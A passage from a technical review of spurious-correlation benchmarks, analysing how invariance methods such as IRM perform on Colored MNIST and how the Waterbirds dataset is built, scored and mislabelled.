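A score of 73.0% corresponds to 96% of digits read correctly. By the same formula, label noise halves the differences in digit-reading accuracy between colour-blind models when they appear in the score. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the greyscale model, at 73.0%, outperforms IRM, at 66.9%, "only slightly". But a colour-blind model scoring 66.9% would read only 84% of digits correctly, making four times as many errors as the greyscale model.

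IRM still uses colour to some extent, though, so misread digits probably explain only part of the shortfall. Its accuracy drops by 3.9 points from training to test, compared with 0.5 points for the greyscale model. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often label 1 occurred at each level of the model's score. The curves for the three environments were similar but not identical, and differed most at extreme scores. The researchers suggest that too few images have such scores to estimate the small differences between the training environments.

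Still, going from 17% to 67% is a large improvement, and other researchers have reproduced it. Creager and colleagues got 65.5% with IRM and 68.4% with their own method, which never saw the environment labels. They reused settings that earlier researchers had found to work, and warn that such results are optimistic. The original code holds out no images coloured like the training images, so anyone who tunes IRM on its held-out images is tuning on the test environment.

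Arjovsky and colleagues point out that some domain adaptation methods could in principle solve Colored MNIST just as well as IRM. These methods make the distribution of the model's scores for each label the same in every environment, which could work here because the digits and labels occur in the same proportions in all three environments. If one environment had many more 7s than another, these methods would wrongly force the distributions to match, whereas IRM in principle would not.

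### One name, several datasets

Researchers have changed the recipe in many ways and usually kept the name. For instance, the software library torch_concepts includes a "color MNIST" with red and green digits in which the task is to tell even numbers from odd ones. Other changes are harder to notice and affect what a score means. The table shows this for three versions by giving the test accuracy of a pure colour rule, a perfect shape rule, and the rule that ERM would learn from unlimited data.

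| Version | Colour rule | Shape rule | Ideal ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| Original without label noise | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten digits, ten colours, 99.5% match in training, random colours in the test | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The last row describes a version popular in research on removing bias from datasets. The model must name the digit itself, and each digit has its own colour in about 99.5% of the training images. ERM tends to fail on this version too, but for a different reason. Shape predicts the label better than colour even in training (100% against 99.5%), so ERM would learn the right rule with unlimited data. But only about 300 of the 60,000 training images have the wrong colour, or 30 per digit, and a network can learn the colours quickly and then memorise the exceptions. A method that finds and emphasises rare examples may do very well here.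 It would face a different problem on the original Colored MNIST, where colour and label disagree on 15% of the training images and most images whose label contradicts their shape are mislabelled.

IRM compares training environments, so it cannot run on the ten-colour version as it stands, because that has only one. Splitting the data into environments might not be enough. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can get much worse when the spurious feature and the label are very strongly linked. A score of 70% is close to the best possible on the original dataset but mediocre on the ten-colour one, where the maximum is 100%.

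The pooled figure of 85% assumes two environments of equal size. If nine tenths of the training images came from the first environment, colour would match the label in 81% of the pooled data, and if nine tenths came from the second, in 89%. The total amount of training data also matters. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) reports that IRM methods which work well in typical settings deteriorate significantly with a slightly larger model or less training data, and explains that IRM turns into ERM once the model overfits. This makes sense, because a model that fits every training label with near-certainty has almost no loss in any environment, and so almost no gradient for IRMv1 to penalize.

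Some researchers test on each of the three environments in turn and report the average. When the first environment is the test, the training data combine colour flip rates of 10% and 90%, so colour matches the label half the time in the pooled data and doesn't help predict it. ERM should learn shape and score 75%. Much the same happens when the second environment is the test. Only testing on the third reproduces the original experiment, where the ideal ERM score is 10%. The average is about 53%, which is close to chance even though ERM succeeds in two cases and fails severely in only one.

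When Le and colleagues used training flip rates of 90% and 10%, IRM matched the greyscale model's accuracy of about 73%. They reasonably conclude that the choice of environments matters for invariance methods, but this version is also much easier. Colour doesn't help predict the label in the pooled data, so an ideal ERM model would ignore it too, and one of the training environments has the same flip rate as the test set. In another experiment, they kept ERM and changed only the data, using the clusters described above to select roughly equal numbers of images that followed and broke the colour pattern. ERM's test accuracy rose from 16.9% to 65.7%, about one point below the original result for IRM.

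## Do invariance methods solve Colored MNIST for the reason they claim?

IRM's test score of 66.9% means its network mostly followed shape. If it read every digit correctly, it followed shape on about seven out of eight test images where shape and colour disagree. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to the invariance penalty, which is supposed to remove any feature whose link to the label varies between environments.

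IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST is not enough to show that it works for the reason it claims, partly because the test environment was used to choose its settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original settings were chosen from many random ones for having the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. Stronger evidence comes from changing the dataset to see whether IRM responds as its explanation predicts, and from working out which prediction rules satisfy its penalty.

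### Changing how much each feature varies

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) kept the average colour flip rate at 20% and varied how much the rate differed between the two training environments. When the rates are the same, comparing the environments cannot reveal that colour is spurious. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the rates differed, and scored above chance once the difference reached 5 percentage points. With larger differences, it approached the 70.6% accuracy of a network trained on greyscale images.

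A further test gave the two environments different amounts of label noise, so that how well shape predicted the label also varied between them. The colour flip rates stayed at 20% and 10%, and the label noise still averaged 25%. IRMv1 scored 66.2% when the noise was equal and 70.4% when it differed by 5 points. When it differed by 10 points, so that the predictive power of shape and colour varied equally, the score was close to 50%. At larger differences, the score fell towards ERM's, which means the network was relying on colour.

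This is the best evidence for the claimed explanation. Colour predicted the training labels better throughout, yet IRMv1 gave more weight to whichever feature varied less. Tuning probably doesn't explain this result, since Choe and colleagues did not choose new settings for each noise level.

Their other extensions had mixed results:

| Version of Colored MNIST | ERM | IRMv1 | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
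| 2 environments, colour flip rates 10% and 30% | 28.5% | 70.1% | – |
| 3 environments in the same range | – | 69.6% | – |
| 10 environments in the same range | – | 68.4% | – |
| 2 classes | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| 5 classes, each with its own colour | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| 10 classes, each with its own colour | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| Weaker colour clue (flip rates 35% and 45%) | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
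| No label noise | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |

Adding environments did not help, perhaps because fitting more of them into the same range made neighbouring ones more alike. Adding classes lowered IRMv1's accuracy by nine points but did not lower the greyscale network's, so the drop did not come from the digits being harder to read. Without label noise, IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM, despite training for 20 times as many steps as usual. Choe and colleagues suggest that the variation in colour was too small to matter when shape was so strongly linked to the label.

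They also built a text version, in which the final punctuation mark of a film review sentence replaces colour as the misleading feature. IRMv1 scored 61.4% when the punctuation pattern was reversed, compared with 30.4% for ERM and 61.5% for a model trained without the misleading punctuation. They chose the settings by accuracy on the test sets, including the reversed one, so these scores are probably optimistic.

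### A rule that passes the check and still uses colour

IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the model's scores by a common factor would lower the loss, a weaker condition than the full IRM constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a non-invariant rule could pass this check and also have a low enough loss to be selected. Kamath and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST with only two bits of input to show that it could.

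In this version the label $y$, the digit bit $x_1$ and the colour bit $x_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. The digit bit differs from the label with probability $\alpha$, the label noise, and the colour bit differs from it with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. A rule outputs $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The sign of $f$ is the predicted label, and the loss is $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, so the ideal output is the average label. With $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$, a rule passes IRMv1's check if

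$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e$$

in every environment. If $b_e$ differs between two environments, the terms containing it must balance separately, which gives $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, so that the rule ignores colour. Then $w_1$ is either $a$, the invariant rule, or 0, which amounts to guessing. The other way is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

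These rules do use colour. They exist only if $a^2 > \tfrac12$, which for a useful digit bit means label noise below about 14.6%. Kamath and colleagues first found them numerically, and Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the IRM paper, then supplied the formula.

The 25% label noise in Colored MNIST makes ERM fail, but it also eliminates the false solutions, so IRMv1 finds the invariant rule in the two-bit version. The formula implies that, with the original colour flip rates of 10% and 20%, IRMv1 would select a rule that uses colour if the label noise were between roughly 5% and 14.6%.

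Kamath and colleagues' main example has 10% label noise. Its colour flip rates are 20% and 25% in training and 90% in testing. The outputs below are for images whose shape indicates label $+1$.

| Rule | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
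| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but their rule works out at 0.30, the figure that Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, give.)

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does here, and raising $\lambda$ increases that reliance. Its rule passes the check because two errors cancel. In the first environment, the average label is 0.946 when shape and colour agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The rule outputs 0.956 and 0.294, which are slightly too high and too low respectively. Scaling up all the outputs would make the first error worse and the second better by the same amount. The errors also cancel in the second environment, although the averages there are 0.929 and 0.5. The rule would fail the full IRM constraint because these averages differ between environments. More training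 environments would not help IRMv1 as long as their colour flip rates stay below about 28%.

However, all three trained rules in the table make the same predictions, because shape always determines the sign of the output. Each rule is therefore right 90% of the time in every environment. The same is true of every false solution given by the formula, since $w_1$ is always larger than $|w_2|$. This failure affects the model's confidence and loss, but not its accuracy, the figure papers usually report for Colored MNIST.

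Sampling error can also make IRMv1 fail when $\lambda$ is large. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRMv1 finds the invariant rule and changed the flip rates by at most half a percentage point, about as much as a finite sample might. After the change, no useful rule passed the check exactly, and a large enough $\lambda$ forced the output to zero. So $\lambda$ must be large enough to suppress colour without forcing the output to zero.

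### Swapping colour and digit

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks, 100 times per method, with settings drawn at random from the original ranges. On the original dataset, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. But the IRMv1 network that best minimized its own training objective did notably worse on the test than always outputting 0. On the version with 10% label noise, the two methods had about the same test loss, whereas the two-bit calculation predicts that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM.

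They then swapped the roles of the two features, so that colour's link to the label was stable and the digit's varied. The two-bit calculation is the same either way, but the networks' results differed. IRMv1 failed most clearly in the swapped version, with a network that processed shape and colour in separate branches. The failure was generally harder to see with the logistic loss, which the original experiment used, but it was again more evident when colour was the invariant feature.

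IRM's explanation involves only how much each feature varies, so the difference suggests that how a network processes shape and colour also matters. A less damaging possibility is that the swapped version with separate branches is closer to the idealized problem, since a network can misread a digit but will rarely misread a colour.

### When a model can tell the environments apart

Even the full IRM constraint has a loophole. It compares images from different environments only when they have the same features, so it holds automatically if the environments share no features. A network could therefore satisfy it by recognising which environment an image comes from and predicting that environment's most common label.

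The original Colored MNIST offers little opportunity for this. The two labels are equally common in each training environment, and so are the two colours. Shape and colour agree on 65% of images in the first environment and 70% in the second, so someone who knew an image's shape and colour could guess its environment correctly only 52.5% of the time.

Guo and colleagues built CMNIST+, a version in which the environment is easier to recognise. It has three colours and a parameter $\rho$ that controls the strength of the colour clue. In the first environment, 90% of images have label 1, and these are mostly green. In the second, only 10% have label 1, and these are mostly blue. Images with label 0 are mostly red in both. They call this strong triangle spuriousness, because environment, colour and label are more closely linked to one another than shape is to the label.

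With $\rho = 0.9$, a model can treat green as a sign of the first environment and any other colour as a sign of the second, then predict the usual label there. This rule is right on 88% of training images, compared with 75% for shape, but on only 35% of test images. Colour doesn't identify the environment perfectly, so the loophole is not completely open, but IRM did get worse as the clue got stronger:

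| Method | $\rho = 0.8$ | $\rho = 0.85$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Distribution matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM with distribution matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Greyscale | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The repair in the fourth row adds a second network that predicts an image's environment from its features and label. The main network is trained to make that prediction fail, which pushes the features for each label towards the same distribution in every environment. The repair helped a great deal at $\rho = 0.8$ and not at all at 0.9. Matching alone did badly, probably because red is equally common within each label in both training environments, so matching does not remove color from the features. Red mostly goes with label 0 in training but with label 1 in the test.

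The loophole may not be the only reason for IRM's decline. If shape predicted the label with 75% accuracy for both low and high digits, as the design intends, at most 75% of the images in any environment could have label 1. In the first environment, 90% do. Shape therefore cannot have the same relation to the label in both training environments, so a strict application of IRM would reject it too.

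In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski construct a model that, according to Kamath and colleagues' summary, nearly minimizes IRMv1's objective and nearly matches true IRM on the training environments, but does no better than ERM on environments far from them. The construction requires training environments that barely overlap, so that the model can memorize how to behave in each, but those of Colored MNIST overlap almost completely.

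Rosenfeld and co-authors also have a positive result for linear models, in which IRMv1 removes the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features. Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, describe this result as limited to binary labels and Gaussian noise. Colored MNIST just meets the condition, with two environments and one spurious feature, whereas the background of a photograph could contribute many features. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that IRMv1 works outside the theorem's setting. IRMv1 fails on the two-bit example with 10% label noise, which also has two environments and one spurious feature.

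IRM can fail when a spurious feature predicts the label equally well in every training environment. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, tested IRM on coloured digits in which each digit had two colours of its own. They tried splitting the training data so that the two colours appeared in a 60:40 ratio in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. IRM's result is unsurprising because each colour occurred with only one digit, so colour predicted the label perfectly in both environments and was invariant by IRM's own definition.

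Galstyan and colleagues had more success with a penalty that uses each image's colour as extra information to discourage features that reveal the colour once the label is known. The model scored about 96% on digits with swapped colours when they selected it by its accuracy on digits in new colours, but 34% when they selected it by its accuracy on the training colours.

### Comparing environments directly

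Huh and Baidya attribute IRMv1's failure to checking each environment separately. Under full IRM, every environment has to meet the same standard, so the environments agree with each other. Under IRMv1, the standard depends on the environment, so two environments can each meet their own standard without agreeing. Several later methods compare the environments directly.

Risk extrapolation, or VREx, penalizes differences between the environments' losses. In the two-bit problem, the losses are equal only if $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/a$. Setting $w_1 = 1/a$ always gives a higher loss than the invariant rule, so VREx selects the invariant rule.

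Huh and Baidya reverse IRM's condition. IRM fixes the features and requires the average label to be the same in every environment, while their principle, MRI, fixes the label and requires the average model output to be the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires the average of output times label to be equal across environments. In the two-bit problem that average is

$$w_1a + w_2b_e$$

and it can be equal in two different environments only if $w_2 = 0$. MRI-v1 therefore has no false solutions there.

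Jin and colleagues' method, ICorr, penalizes differences between environments in the covariance of output and label. With balanced labels, this is the same condition MRI-v1 uses. They designed ICorr for environments with different amounts of random noise in the images. Noise raises the loss even for a model that uses only shape, so VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments, can penalize a model for using shape. The noise should not affect the covariance, because it is unrelated to the label.

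Jin and colleagues compared these methods on the standard Colored MNIST and on a version with noise added to the images in the second training environment. They also included Fishr, which penalizes differences between environments in how much the loss gradients vary. The scores are averages over 100 runs, measured on test images without noise.

| Method | Standard training images | Noise in one environment |
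|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.1% | 35.4% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 36.9% |
| VREx | 69.0% | 43.2% |
| Fishr | 69.1% | 37.0% |
| ICorr | 68.3% | 53.7% |

On the standard images, the four invariance methods score within two points of each other, so the dataset hardly distinguishes between them, even though IRMv1 has false solutions in the two-bit problem and VREx and ICorr do not. With noise, ICorr has the best average, but its accuracy ranged from 26.7% to 69.4% across runs, so it is not reliable either. Jin and colleagues recorded only test accuracies that were below the training accuracy, so the test set influenced which results they counted.

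MRI also works for a different reason from the one behind IRM. Its condition is a weaker form of the one behind conditional domain adaptation, an alternative that Arjovsky and colleagues thought could work equally well. It relies on the same constant proportions of digits and labels.

Suppose instead that high digits made up 80% of one environment and 50% of another, with 25% label noise in both. A high digit would still have label 1 in 75% of cases, so IRM would treat shape as stable. But high digits would make up 92% of label-1 images in the first environment and 75% in the second, so conditional matching would wrongly treat shape as unstable. The full MRI principle would too, and Huh and Baidya acknowledge that it requires constant proportions. Colored MNIST keeps these proportions constant by design, so it cannot show what happens when they vary.

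### What a pass and a failure establish

Huh and Baidya report losses as well as accuracies on the original Colored MNIST, which allows a more direct check for invariance. A rule that uses only shape should have the same loss in training and in the test, because shape has the same relation to the label in both. A model that always gives each label a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The table includes IRMv1 trained with the usual penalty and with an augmented Lagrangian, an optimization method that enforces the constraint by gradually adjusting an extra term.

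| Method | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| IRMv1, penalty | 23% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| ERM, colours unrelated to labels | 74% | 0.57 | 0.58 |

By accuracy, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 are practically tied at 66% and 65%. But the loss of IRMv1 rises by 0.07 from training to test and ends up no better than guessing, while that of MRI-v1 rises by only 0.01. On a second version with less label noise, IRMv1 scored 91% and MRI-v1 90%, yet the loss rose from 0.17 to 0.47 for IRMv1 and from 0.25 to 0.29 for MRI-v1. (The paper gives the label noise in that version as 10%, which would limit a shape rule to 90%. The reference model scored 94%, so the true figure was probably nearer 5%.)

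A pass on Colored MNIST, meaning an accuracy close to that of a greyscale model, therefore shows that the network's predictions mostly follow shape. Colour can still affect the network's confidence, and something other than an invariance penalty may explain the pass. In the experiment by Le and colleagues in the previous section, ordinary ERM scored almost as well as IRM once the researchers had rebalanced the training images. The experiments in which Choe and colleagues varied the label noise are better evidence about the mechanism than any single score, because the network switched from shape to colour as shape became the less stable feature.

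A failure is harder to interpret, because a low score can result from poor optimization or from environments in which the spurious feature really is stable, as in Galstyan and colleagues' data. The second and third rows of the table use the same constraint, and the difference between 23% and 66% comes from how the researchers enforced it. The loss of 0.69 in the second row suggests that the penalty had driven the outputs almost to zero, so that accuracy depended on the signs of tiny numbers. The two-bit example is stronger evidence against IRMv1, because there the rule that uses colour is the exact solution to IRMv1's optimization problem, and better optimization would only bring a model closer to it.

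## How is Waterbirds built, and what does it measure?

The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds, such as sparrows and woodpeckers. Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or forest. The bird predicts the label almost perfectly and the background only 95% of the time, yet ordinary networks still rely on the background. In the original Colored MNIST, by contrast, ERM fails because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

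### Cutting and pasting

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species name and a segmentation mask, which marks the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues sorted the species into waterbirds and landbirds. Their waterbirds are seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and what they call waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird, including the kingfishers, although several of those in CUB live mainly on fish.

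The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of about 10 million photographs of scenes. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. If $M$ is the mask (1 for bird pixels, 0 elsewhere), $B$ the bird photograph and $S$ the scene, each pixel of the finished picture is

$$X = M \cdot B + (1-M) \cdot S$$

The bird's original surroundings disappear, so a gull photographed at sea can end up in a bamboo forest.

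In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official test photographs for testing and set aside a random fifth of its training photographs for validation. In both of those sets, half the birds of each class appear on each background. The released dataset contains these groups:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
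| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Waterbirds on land are rare in the training set because only 5% of waterbirds appear on land and there are more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 on land backgrounds, but waterbirds outnumber landbirds by less than 6 to 1 on water backgrounds. A network that relies on the background will therefore tend to do worst on waterbirds on land, and a low score on that group partly reflects the shortage of waterbirds in general.

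The photographs differ in size and shape, so researchers make them uniform before training. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), for example, resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. The crop removes about 6% of the picture at each edge, mostly background.

Sagawa and colleagues' code repository, *group DRO*, includes the script that builds the dataset. Running it produces a variant of the released dataset, because the script's random choices differ between runs. This matters most for the smallest group, where a new run would pick a different 56 photographs. Scores on a regenerated dataset are therefore not strictly comparable with scores on the released one.

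### Two accuracy figures

Papers usually report an average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds. The average is not the share of test pictures that the model gets right. Sagawa and colleagues calculate the accuracy on each test group and then weight the groups by their share of the training data:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{avg}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g^{\mathrm{train}}}{n^{\mathrm{train}}}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$$

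The reported average estimates how well the model would do on new data with the same group proportions as the training set. A rule that uses only the background gets 50% of the test pictures right, but its reported average is 95%. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average, so even a model that misclassified all of them could average 98.8%. The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data had an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

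SpuCo, a software package for research on spurious correlations, uses the same arrangement of a balanced test set and a reweighted average. Its documentation explains that a test set with the training proportions might contain no examples at all from some groups. In Waterbirds such a test set would contain about 64 waterbirds on land, enough for a rough estimate only. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the group has $n$ test pictures, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

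$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives the resulting 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for waterbirds on land.

| True accuracy | Test set (642 pictures) | Validation set (133) | Test set with training proportions (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±3.8 | ±8.3 | ±12.0 |
| 90% | ±2.3 | ±5.1 | ±7.3 |

Averaging over several training runs does not remove this error, because every run is tested on the same 642 pictures. A published gap of one or two points between methods may therefore be due to chance. Comparing two models picture by picture is more precise, as it was for MNIST. Suppose only the first model misclassifies 30 of the 642 pictures, and only the second misclassifies another 15. The difference of 15 pictures is 2.3 points, about the same as the margin of error for a single model with 90% accuracy, but it exceeds Yadav and Bottou's threshold for a paired comparison, $1.7\sqrt{45}$,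 or about 11 pictures.

Picking the lowest of several noisy accuracies also biases the result slightly downward. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on both waterbird groups, the lower of the two measured accuracies will be about 0.7 percentage points too low on average.

Worst-group accuracy is only an indirect measure of how much a model relies on the background. Because the pictures are composites, researchers can measure this reliance directly by putting the same bird on the other kind of background and checking whether the prediction changes. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) did this for several training methods. An ERM network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% and changed its prediction on 13.1% of test pictures. A network trained with IRM had a better worst-group accuracy, 77.1%, but relied more on the background, changing its prediction on 15.7% of pictures. IRM raised accuracy on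 waterbirds on land by more than five points and lowered it on landbirds on water by more than seven.

Worst-group accuracy can rise when no model has improved. Suppose one model gets 95% of waterbirds on land right but only 55% of landbirds on water, and another has the opposite scores. If a coin toss decides which model classifies each image, the expected accuracy is 75% on both groups. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, analyse this kind of mixing as a loophole in regulation, because a company could pass a requirement by combining two models that each fail it. They say that accuracy as measured in group DRO, the training method Sagawa and colleagues were studying, has this problem.

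### How the design differs from Colored MNIST

| | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched by the core feature in training | 75% | about 100% |
| Labels matched by the spurious feature in training | 85% | 95% |
| Labels matched by the spurious feature in the test | 10% | 50% |
| What ERM would use with unlimited data | colour | the bird |
| Extra information about training images | environment | group |
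| Correlation shift (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Sagawa and colleagues added no label noise, so with enough data, relying on the background instead of the bird would not help ERM. But the training set contains only 240 pictures in which bird and background don't match, and a large network can memorise them. Networks that rely on the background therefore fail for much the same reason as on the ten-colour version of Colored MNIST. The lack of label noise also makes the rare pictures more useful than in the original Colored MNIST. A duck in a forest nearly always has the right label, so a method can give such pictures more weight without emphasising many errors.

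The two datasets also give training methods different information. Colored MNIST has two training environments for IRM to compare. Waterbirds has a single training set, but each picture is labeled by background as well as bird. Group DRO uses these labels to minimize the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. IRM needs the data split into environments first, and Alavi's IRM results relied on group labels.

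A model that follows colour scores far below chance in the Colored MNIST test. In the Waterbirds test, the background carries no information about the label, so a model that uses only the background gets half the pictures right, the same as random guessing. The four group scores differ, though, because the background model scores 100% on two groups and 0% on the others, while random guessing scores about 50% on all four.

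The correlation shift in the table's last row is calculated with the formula from *OoD-Bench*, using colour or background as the feature $z$. The shift in Waterbirds is less than half that in Colored MNIST, mainly because the Waterbirds test set removes the correlation instead of reversing it. Diversity shift, calculated the same way, is zero in both datasets because every colour and both kinds of background occur in both the training and test data.

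### A meadowlark among the waterbirds

Waterbirds has a labelling error. The original script looks for the names of waterbirds anywhere in a species name, so it finds "tern" in "Western". According to Alavi, it therefore labels the Western Meadowlark, a grassland bird, and the Western Wood-Pewee, a small flycatcher, as waterbirds. Alavi matched whole words instead and found 43 waterbird species with 2,483 photographs, or 21.1% of CUB, compared with about 23% under the original labels.

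A third species also seems to be mislabeled. The released dataset has 2,663 waterbird pictures, 180 more than Alavi counted, and CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the difference is about three species. The third is almost certainly the Eastern Towhee, a large sparrow whose name also contains "tern". Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues reported in *MaskTune* (2022) that some landbirds had been labeled as waterbirds because of similar names, and released a corrected dataset. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the meadowlark and the wood-pewee as waterbirds.

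The 180 pictures make up 1.5% of the dataset but nearly 7% of the waterbirds. If they are spread evenly, about 43 of the 642 test images labeled as waterbirds on land actually show landbirds. A model that identified every bird correctly would then score about 93% on that group. A model can score higher by learning to classify meadowlarks, pewees and towhees as waterbirds, because the training labels contain the same error. The label noise in Colored MNIST is random, so no model can predict it on new images.

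The error also affects training. About four of the 56 training waterbirds on land probably belong to these three species. Those pictures show landbirds on land but are labelled "waterbird", and a method that gives this group extra weight also gives them extra weight. The counts alone don't show how much this changes the scores, but when two methods both score above 90%, part of the difference between them may come from how well they learned the three mislabelled species.

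### Pasted birds and missing habitats

Researchers classify Waterbirds in different ways. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) call it synthetic in *AIM*. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use it in *SWORDBENCH* to test ways of removing a concept from a model's internal representation of an image. They group it with collections such as CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, and separate it from tasks in which the concept is added synthetically. Both classifications are reasonable, because each Waterbirds image combines a bird from one real photograph with a scene from another.

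The pasting can be visible. If the mask covers only the bird and not its branch, a perching bird may hang in mid-air over a lake. The light on the bird may not match the light in the scene, and the bird may be far too large for the trees around it. Every picture in every group is a composite, so these flaws do not by themselves reveal the label. But they may make the bird stand out more than it would in an ordinary photograph, where leaves can hide part of it and its shadow falls on the ground. An imprecise mask could also include a thin edge of the original sea or foliage, which would be a faint clue to the bird's real habitat, even in the groups where the new background does not match that habitat.

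The range of scenes is also narrow, with two kinds of forest representing land and two kinds of open water representing water. There are no beaches, marshes, fields, gardens or snow, although many of the birds in CUB live in such places. A network could probably separate most of the backgrounds by colour and texture alone. The categories also overlap, because a photograph of a lake often includes a wooded shore. A landbird pasted in front of those trees counts as a landbird on water, even if the visible background is mostly forest.

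In nature, a bird's habitat is some evidence of its species. Suppose a blurred bird appears against water, and its appearance alone makes "landbird" seem twice as likely as "waterbird". In data like the training set, a waterbird is 19 times as likely as a landbird to appear on water, so the background changes the odds to 19 to 2 in favour of "waterbird", a probability of about 90%. In the test set, the two classes are equally likely to appear on water, so the odds should stay at 2 to 1 in favour of "landbird", and a model that used the background as it did in training would make a worse prediction.

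Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that discarding the background is at odds with human vision, which relies on context to detect and recognise objects. A birdwatcher who saw a blurred shape far out at sea would be right to consider a gull before a woodpecker. High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds shows that a model can recognise birds when the habitat is misleading, but not that it uses habitat sensibly when the habitat is informative. A model that ignored habitat would lose little accuracy on Waterbirds, because most of the birds are large and sharp enough to recognise without it.

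### Removing the exceptions, or adding a second clue

Alshami and colleagues use two versions of Waterbirds, the standard one and one in which all training birds match their backgrounds. The standard version has 240 training pictures of landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, which show that the label depends on the bird. The 100% version has none, so group DRO cannot give those groups more weight. Bird type and background type then fit the training labels equally well, like shape and location in the stars-and-moons example from the first section, and even unlimited training data would not show which of them the developer meant.

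A method that succeeds on the 100% version must therefore bring in information or an assumption from elsewhere. Alshami and colleagues propose a method that makes a network select which regions of its internal feature maps to keep before it classifies the image. They conjecture that this restriction leads the network to keep the features that generalize best. For Waterbirds, they also add a penalty that pushes the kept area towards 25% or 35%. This favours small, compact objects over scenery, but a quarter of a picture can still contain plenty of water, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will keep the bird. They also run the method on TravelingBirds, a related dataset of CUB birds on backgrounds that correlate with the label in training but not in the test.

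Alavi's Waterbirds-2S adds a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark as a second misleading clue alongside the background. In the training pictures, the background matches the label 95% of the time and the watermark matches it 90% of the time. A network trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) relied on both clues, and its accuracy was 98.9% on new pictures with the same proportions as the training set but 66.5% on the worst group.

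To reduce a network's reliance on a clue, Alavi randomized that clue in every training picture, for instance by replacing each background with a land or water scene chosen without regard to the label. Randomizing one clue can make a model do worse when the other clue misleads it. In the simplified linear model that Alavi uses to explain this, a clue that matches the label with probability $\rho$ has the weight

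$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

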